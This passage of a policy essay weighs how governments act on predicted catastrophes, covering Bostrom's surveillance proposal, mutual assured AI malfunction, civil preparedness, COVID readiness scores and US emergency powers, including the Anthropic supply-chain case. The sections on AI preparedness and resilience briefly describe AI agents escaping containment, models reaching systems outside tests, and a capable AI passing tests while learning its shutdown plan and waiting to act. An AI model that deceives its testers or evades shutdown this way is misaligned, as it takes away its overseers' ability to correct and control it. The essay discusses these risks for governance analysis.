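Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and human motives vary so widely that somebody will always be willing to do the worst. His main remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. As an extreme illustration, he describes a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene when it detects any.

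Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. If one person in ten million would use the homemade bomb, then 800 people in a world of eight billion would. Police who stop 99% of them still miss eight. Even if police stop 99.9%, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 55%.

The main practical difficulty is telling bombers from innocent people. With the same numbers, an AI that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag 800,000 innocent people, a thousand for every real bomber. Buying the materials would be a poor warning sign, because in Bostrom's example they are in every kitchen. Until someone draws the black ball, the police wouldn't know what to look for. Bostrom argues for preparing early because, he says, nobody could build such a system in the days after the discovery.

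In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that a world government could turn totalitarian and last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its subjects a better way of life. A system built to prevent a permanent disaster might therefore lead to permanent totalitarian rule.

Bostrom accepts much of this, and warns that even a surveillance system kept on standby could fall into the wrong hands. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or call for the tags. He suggests only that countries consider developing the capacity for such surveillance in case they need it. Whether that is wise depends on how likely a black ball is compared with a lasting tyranny, and there are no observed frequencies from which to estimate either.

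Watching a scarce ingredient would be much less intrusive than watching everyone. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can restrict advanced AI chips. These controls wouldn't help with a bomb made from household goods, but most dangerous technologies so far have needed something hard to get.

### Sabotage between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to threaten preemption against each other. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so MAIM is a form of deterrence. But the threatened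 attack would be preventive in the lawyers' sense, because the victim wouldn't yet have attacked anyone.

The argument has four premises:

- A successful project would endanger other states, because its owner could dominate them or might lose control of the AI.
- Rivals would notice the project in time.
- They could disable it, with anything from covert interference in training to missiles aimed at data centres.
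- The state building the AI would expect this and hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation among AI powers, and they use this to argue against an American crash programme. To make MAIM safer, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens in those data centres.

The weakest premise is probably that a state would notice a rival's bid for superintelligence in time. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but no comparable event marks the start of such a bid. Spies may be able to count chips and measure electricity use, but they could miss a better algorithm running in the same building on the same power. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Even METR, which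 had Anthropic's cooperation and private evidence, could only roughly estimate the company's rate of progress, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

Poor warning is dangerous when the stakes seem enormous. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's success at 1,000, and the harm from striking the rival's data centres, including any retaliation, at 100. If the strike is certain to work, the government has a reason to strike once it is more than 10% sure that the rival is close. If the strike has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 20%. The threshold falls as the government's fear of superintelligence grows, until the government is following something close to Cheney's rule.

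The threat could also cause the race it is meant to prevent. A country that expects sabotage has good reasons to hide its data centres, spread them out and work faster, all of which make its intentions harder to judge. And sabotage may delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. Defenders of MAIM can fairly point out that Stuxnet didn't start a war.

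Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, and that the alternatives are worse. The Cold War gives them some support, since neither side always knew what would provoke the other. A government unsure where a red line is may well stay far away from it if it is cautious, but if it is frightened, it may decide that its rival has already crossed the line.

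The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. They show that leaders consider preventive attacks on a rising rival but have also chosen to tolerate the rival instead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

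Hendrycks and colleagues write that no power dares attempt an outright grab for a monopoly, but also that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way. They could reconcile these claims by saying that a company's project isn't yet a state's bid for dominance, but rivals would then need a way to tell when it becomes one. Without that, MAIM is hard to test, because if nobody sabotages a data centre, deterrence may have worked, or governments may not have believed in superintelligence. It would be better evidence if a government slowed or opened up a project because it feared sabotage.

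Transparency is the most promising of the paper's safeguards because it would let a suspicious government check before acting, as inspectors could have continued to do in Iraq. But an inspector who learns what a data centre is doing also learns how to disable it. Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying for Washington in the 1990s, and it later emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy.

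## Preparedness: readiness for an event that may come anyway

Precaution and preemption aim to stop an event, while preparedness means planning for the possibility that it happens anyway. A city can't prevent an earthquake, but it can strengthen its bridges, store water and decide who will run the hospitals if the power fails. Anderson explains that planners do this to keep the effects of a disaster from spreading through the systems that people depend on. They have to do most of this work in advance, even though it only helps once a disaster has happened.

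Preparedness also requires less knowledge of the future. A hospital generator is useful after a flood, a bombing or a cyberattack, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is coming. If five unrelated causes each have a 1% chance of cutting the power in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 4.9%. The generator may be worth buying even if none of the five causes would justify it alone.

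### From civil defence to vital systems

American civil defence at first meant helping bombed cities through evacuation, rescue and the repair of local services. After the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s, planners expected to lose whole cities and began to ask how the rest of the country could carry on. Collier and Lakoff's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* describes how the Office of Defense Mobilization recorded about 20,000 factories and the 400 largest power stations on computer tape, then calculated which ones a hypothetical attack would destroy.

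A list of destroyed buildings couldn't show the full effect of an attack, because a factory that survives is useless without its suppliers. At congressional hearings in 1956, the analyst Walmer Strope described a dry dock that could withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but depended on a power plant that could withstand only 5, so strengthening the dock further would achieve nothing. By 1960 researchers were applying the same reasoning to the national petroleum pipeline network.

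Planners later applied these methods to other disasters. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Lakoff explains that the Carter administration merged civil defence with disaster relief in a new agency, FEMA. Its planners adopted "all-hazards planning", which builds abilities most disasters call for, such as early warning and coordination between agencies. By 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had chosen 15 scenarios, including an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic and a major hurricane. It used them to list the tasks each disaster would involve and assign them to agencies.

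### The UK Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's preparedness law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Castle Point Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* explains that the government updated a 1948 civil defence law after the fuel protests and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001. Part 1 of the UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) contains all the main steps of preparedness. This section illustrates them with an invented council beside a river.

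| Step | What the Act provides | What the council does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a generic event | It defines an emergency mostly by its effects, such as loss of life, homelessness, or disruption of food, water or energy supplies | Plans for 2,000 people losing their homes overnight |
| Find weak points | Public bodies must assess the risk of an emergency from time to time | Discovers that its control room is in the flood zone |
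| Build capacity | They must maintain plans to keep working and to limit the harm | Moves the control room and arranges to use schools as rest centres |
| Rehearse | Ministers can require exercises and staff training | Opens a rest centre one Saturday and finds that nobody has the key |
| Revise | Public bodies must consider whether a new assessment calls for changes to their plans | Gives keys to three people |

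Anderson uses British planning under this law to show what preparedness protects. Cities set up rest centres and emergency medical centres for everyone, regardless of legal status. They also have anonymous industrial units with backup communications to keep businesses operating.

Collier and Lakoff argue in *Vital Systems Security* (2015) that this kind of planning doesn't need extraordinary executive powers, because it makes emergencies a normal part of constitutional government. That is true of the steps in the table. But Part 2 of the same Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, so a government can easily combine this planning with extraordinary powers.

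### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Government scientists identified a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall how little time officials had to respond. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point, which would have delayed any new production by months.

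A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Congress budgeted $137 million for a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. Clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, at about $3 each, but the pandemic never came. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Hour Detroit's *The Way It Was* reports 54 cases by mid-December, and the government halted the campaign on 16 December. The Centers for Disease Control now estimates that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 in total.

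One member of the government's advisory committee had wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus spread. This would have been closer to pure preparedness, since vaccinating healthy people was already an attempt to stop the epidemic. But influenza might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. If about 25 people died of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and early vaccination would have saved 10,000 more lives than a stockpile in a real pandemic, then vaccinating early was the better choice whenever the chance of a pandemic was above 0.25%. In March, officials had good reason to think it was higher.

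The case for vaccinating weakened as months passed and nobody found the virus spreading. Sencer and Millar admit that President Ford's personal involvement made the campaign harder to change or stop, but they still conclude that the government was right to risk overreacting. Sencer had run the Centers for Disease Control and lost his job over the campaign, so he had a reason to defend it. The calculation does support the original decision, but not continuing for ten weeks without a rule for when to pause.

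### Prevention and ordinary public services

Critics complain that preparedness treats disaster as inevitable. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay on British exercises, describes counterterrorism sessions for shops, hotels and nightclubs whose scenarios begin when a bomb goes off. Trainers tell the participants that another attack is certain, and the participants practise what to do in the first 5, 15 and 40 minutes without discussing why anyone planted the bomb.

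This is a fair description of the exercises, but a nightclub manager can do far more about blocked exits than about the causes of terrorism. The Act also requires public bodies to plan both to prevent emergencies and to limit their effects. The essay wrongly claims that the Act lists strikes and protests as emergencies, although the Act's definition of an emergency is broad enough to cover a strike that cuts off fuel.

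A more serious objection is that preparedness distracts from the conditions that make a disaster deadly. After Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, Lakoff pointed out that planners ask about evacuation routes and hospital beds but don't count poverty or lack of health insurance as measures of readiness. A family without a car may be unable to follow even an excellent evacuation plan.

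Collier and Lakoff, in *Biosecurity Interventions*, report that US government spending on civilian biodefence research rose about 26-fold, from $294.8 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. The increase shows how concerned the government was about biological attack, but not that the money came out of ordinary health care. Their example of disease surveillance is better evidence that the two compete for resources. Federal security planners wanted a system sensitive enough to catch any possible attack, but local health departments, whose staff would be needed to investigate the alarms, objected that false ones would waste staff time.

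### What COVID-19 showed about readiness scores

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both countries then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that neither readiness score was correlated with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. Most published studies were similarly critical of the index, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

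The index did better over a longer period. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. The scores then accounted for about 30% of the variation in death rates, though the countries were few and fairly similar.

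Part of the early result came from poor counting. Suppose 200 people in every 100,000 die in a badly prepared country that records 30% of its deaths, and 100 in every 100,000 die in a well-prepared country that records 90%. The official figures will be 60 and 90, so the better-prepared country looks worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for such gaps and for national income. After these corrections, a 10% higher index score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate after the first 100 days, although reported cases had shown no such relationship. Preparedness probably helped, but *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the differences between countries as incompletely explained.

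Britain shows how a high score can mislead. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's Statement* concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because its plans were for influenza. It also says that health and social care had been running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, and that widespread ill health had made the population more vulnerable. These findings support Lakoff's point about living conditions and mean that ordinary public services are a large part of preparedness.

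### Planning for an AI emergency

Researchers have proposed similar planning for AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tests the US government's readiness against three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model's weights, and users of a public model get around its safeguards to make biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI company staff, a hotline for whistleblowers, inspectors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers for action, and regular drills.

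Many of these measures are meant to detect danger early, because responding later may be impossible. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights, so most planning for theft has to be preventive. In the loss-of-control scenario, they want the government to halt development and secure the model within 48 hours of the first warning signs. They also think the best time to intervene is before AI starts rapidly improving itself.

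*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes something close to Strope's search for weak links. STPA is an engineering method for working out how a chain of controls could fail. Companies could tell governments about the possible failures they find, for use in response plans and exercises.

Interest in AI emergency preparedness extends to China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that prominent Chinese scientists joined a 2024 call for AI emergency institutions, and that China's existing emergency law already covers prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for rating preparedness, such as whether a plan covers AI and whether officials have held an AI exercise since 2024. COVID-19 suggests that such ratings can mislead, because a government can have a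 plan and hold an exercise but still prepare for the wrong event.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main defence against AI catastrophes. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation is hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training becomes cheaper, and it can fail completely after a single leak. It also concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few models that may share a flaw. Resilience helps regardless of who has the AI. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

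Supporters of restrictions can reply that limiting access for a while gives people time to build defences. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses both limits on access and resilience, but relies much more on resilience. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also told officials to make defensive tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

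The order also called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. These provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft, and that the administration dropped a stricter version after companies complained of overregulation.

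Thirty days is useful only if defenders can act on what they learn in that time. If a hospital takes 60 days to install a fix and the public gets the model after 30, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises three other concerns: major developers could decline to take part, the order relies on existing budgets, and a central store of sensitive information about models and software flaws would attract hackers.

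### What resilience can absorb

Resilience works when people can still repair the damage afterwards, which is more likely for some AI dangers than for others.

| Danger | What recovery requires | How far resilience helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud | Backups, software fixes, ways to work offline | A great deal |
| An engineered pandemic | Early detection, vaccines, spare hospital capacity | Partly, though many people could die first |
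| Theft of model weights | Nobody can recover every copy | It limits what thieves can do with the model |
| AI agents that escape but that people can still stop | The ability to trace them and shut down servers | A great deal, if responders are fast enough |
| Permanent loss of control | People would need power that they no longer have | It can make the event less likely but can't repair it |

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that loss of control would arrive suddenly. They expect organisations to adopt AI gradually and to withhold important powers from systems that haven't proved reliable. Small failures would then come first, and people would respond by limiting what AI systems may do, auditing them and keeping ways to switch them off. On this view, resilience also helps prevent loss of control. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives this some support, because people could still stop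 them afterwards.

The same incident worries people on the other side, because it shows that containment can fail before a company has deliberately given its AI much power. Emergency planners also usually prepare for storms and viruses, which can't study the response plan and work around it. A sufficiently capable AI might behave well in every test, learn how its operators intend to shut it down and wait to act until they no longer can. If companies use AI to speed up AI research, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, there may be only days or months to learn from smaller failures.

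Both sides can support backups, drills and secure data centres, but they disagree about whether governments should also restrict AI before it has caused a disaster. Severe restrictions would concentrate power and slow down useful defences for little benefit if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if they are wrong, a government that relied on resilience alone would have no chance to correct its mistake. Executive Order 14409 does little to guard against that, because its tests cover only hacking abilities and developers can decline to take part.

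## From predicted danger to emergency powers

Officials need legal power to act on a predicted danger, so someone first has to turn the prediction into a finding the law recognises. A president can't demand a company's test results, or keep a coal plant open after its owner has decided to close it, just because a forecast is alarming.

### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue leaves ordinary politics, where people bargain over it, when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. Leaders may then break the usual rules to deal with it.

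Suppose a minister warns parliament that a foreign company could switch off the country's phone network during a war. In securitisation theory, the minister is the speaker, parliament is the audience, the country is the thing to be protected, and the loss of the network is the threat to its survival. The extraordinary measure might be a power to remove the company's equipment without a hearing. If parliament refuses to grant it, the minister has made only a "securitising move", and the phone network remains under ordinary regulation.

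Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argue that a successful appeal to a threat usually includes a point of no return and a way out. They don't try to establish whether the threat is real. They also think governments should generally keep issues in ordinary politics where they can, because talk of survival cuts debate short.

In *State of Exception* (2005), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that governments use emergencies to suspend the law while claiming to defend it, and that this has become a normal way to govern. His main recent example is President Bush's order of November 2001, which let the military detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Agamben saw the detainees at Guantánamo Bay as people without any legal status, neither prisoners of war nor accused criminals. That was close to the truth for several years, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge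 their detention in court.

Anderson's *Emergency Futures* (2017) draws attention to a more hopeful side of emergencies. People who call something an emergency, whether they are presidents or protesters, are also claiming that there is still an interval in which action can change the outcome. For predictions about AI, this is the most useful of the three accounts, because one can ask how long the interval is supposed to last and check later whether the danger arrived.

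### Permission in advance

American emergency law relies mostly on powers that Congress grants in advance by statute. Years later, an official makes a finding that activates those powers and then orders a measure. Courts or Congress may review the measure, which lasts until it expires or someone revokes it.

| Step | 2023 AI reporting rule | 2025 energy emergency | 2026 designation of Anthropic |
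|---|---|---|---|
| Standing statute | Defense Production Act (1950) | National Emergencies Act (1976) and the laws it unlocks | Two procurement security laws |
| Executive finding | The government needs information about powerful AI for national defence | Energy supply is far too small | Using Claude creates a supply chain risk |
| Measure | Developers report on very large training runs | Agencies speed up permits for energy projects | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic's products |
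| Review | No court ruled on it | The Senate voted against ending it | One court struck down the action under one law, and another upheld it under the other |
| Expiry | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | One year, unless the president renews it | None |

This sequence doesn't fit securitisation theory well. A president who uses a standing statute doesn't have to persuade an audience first, because Congress accepted emergency powers in principle decades earlier, without knowing what the threat would be. Any persuading happens afterwards, when judges or legislators review the measure.

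Review by Congress is a weak check. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Expiry is also a weak check, because presidents can renew an emergency each year. They have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. Agamben is right that emergencies can become permanent, but this one did so through annual renewals under a statute, without any suspension of the law.

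### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and expand factories the armed forces needed. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence to cover energy and critical infrastructure, among other things. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for using the law as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

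In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's power to collect information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model weights and report the results of safety tests. The order partly addressed dangers that had not yet appeared, including models that could evade human control through deception.

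An AI chip of that period could perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 29,000 chips 100 days. No publicly known model had used that much computation when Biden signed the order. Operations are easy to count, but they become a worse guide to danger over time. If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the operations and would not have to report the new model.

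The order was mild for an emergency measure. It didn't stop anyone from training AI models, and the Act's maximum fine for withholding information was $10,000, although it also allowed up to a year in prison. Critics still objected that Congress never meant the Act to be used to oversee AI. The Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations in September 2024 but didn't complete them, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called his predecessor's policy an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

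### The energy emergency

On the same day, 20 January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. Its stated reasons are high prices, an unreliable grid and dependence on hostile foreign suppliers. The order also predicts that the situation will soon get much worse because of the energy needed for "the next generation of technology". That phrase is the closest it comes to mentioning AI, although people often describe the order as an emergency declared for AI.

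Trump was more explicit the next day, when he said at the announcement of a huge private data centre project that emergency declarations would help to get it built. The connection entered the legal texts in April 2025, when Executive Order 14262, on the electric grid, cited the growth of AI data centres as one cause of a surge in demand. AI, which had been a minor and implicit part of the original finding, thus became an explicit reason for later measures.

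The Interior Department cut some environmental reviews from about a year to 14 days, and others from two years to 28 days. In May 2025 the Energy Department used a separate emergency power to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was days from closing. That order lasted 90 days, and the department has renewed it repeatedly.

The forecast behind the emergency was reasonable but uncertain. In December 2024 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Demand at the upper figure could strain some regional grids. But the order's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which developers can often build faster than gas or nuclear plants. This suggests that electricity for new technology was not the main concern. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to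 end the emergency.

### Anthropic as a supply chain risk

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

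On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

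The written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the department with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, demanded a role in approving operations and became more hostile in the press.

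Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims in one of the cases. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) tests Michael's prediction against the record. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't reach it, see what users ask it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

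Lin also found that officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying they were "very close here". Weeks later the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had broken the procurement law. The law requires an official to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

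The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, ruling for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. In April the court had already refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

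The statutes partly explain the difference. The older law, which Lin applied, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was anything like an enemy. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority still read the law too broadly by using dictionary definitions of key terms, when Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat.

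The judges also disagreed about how much evidence a predicted danger needs. Lin looked for a way Anthropic could carry out the sabotage and found none. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that Claude was unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks are true of every advanced AI model. If unpredictability is enough, an official could designate any AI company, and the choice would depend on something else, such as the company's relationship with the department.

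Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the designation. Commanders who depend on an AI model face uncertainty if its maker reserves control over lawful military uses. Even if Anthropic can't alter an installed model, it trains the next one. This is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, as Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting. Hegseth's announcement did roughly the latter.

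Both rulings can stand, because the Washington ruling leaves in place the exclusion of Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's covers the wider ban. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

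### The order, the accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026, four days after that ruling, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a poll he had held on his social network, 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

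The order applies to what agencies write from now on, including letters, websites and reports. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system, even an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

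The order gives nobody power over a company, but it will make debate harder to follow. Few researchers would say that superintelligence, as they use the word, exists yet. A reader who learns from an official website that a tax office uses Super Intelligence may conclude that the predicted technology has arrived, or that calls to ban superintelligence extend to tax software.

On the same day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The clause about hacking reflects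 earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside a test.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Even a voluntary promise can have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public commitments mislead consumers.

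A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has 120 days to report, which gives it until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October.

Companies also make voluntary agreements because of powers officials could use against them. Lin could examine the government's reasons only because Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms. If Amodei had accepted them in February, the result would have been an ordinary contract with two clauses missing. No official would have made a finding for a judge to review, and the public might never have learned about the threat.

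To judge whether an agreement of this kind was voluntary, it helps to know whether officials named a penalty for refusing, had the legal power to impose it, and set a deadline. Hegseth named a penalty, set a deadline, and at least claimed to have the power. None of the published accounts of the September accord describes a penalty or a deadline. Six companies that sell to the government, or hope to, had just seen what happened to one of them, but that isn't evidence that anyone threatened them. Executive Order 14409's arrangement for early access to models is also voluntary on paper, and the same questions apply when officials privately ask a developer to take part.

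### Nation or humanity

There were three appeals in late 2026 for people to accept unusual measures because of where AI is heading. One is Sanders's December speech on AI. Another is Andy Burnham's statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published. The third is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal.

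| Appeal | Danger | Who is to be protected | What should happen | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI is a "national emergency" | First of all, the American nation | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence | None; his bill is not law |
| Burnham | AI may soon improve itself without human direction | Humans everywhere | Countries agree that people must always keep control | None yet |
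| *Qiushi* | Models show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could follow | The human species | Stronger global governance | None; it is an essay |

Sanders used the words presidents use to invoke their emergency powers, but a senator can't declare a national emergency. In securitisation theory, he made a securitising move that its audience, Congress and the public, has yet to accept. Burnham leads a government and could propose emergency laws, but he wants international principles before a British AI bill. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the *Qiushi* essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is a sign of what the Party allows its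 members to discuss, and possibly of what its leaders think, but it doesn't commit China to anything.

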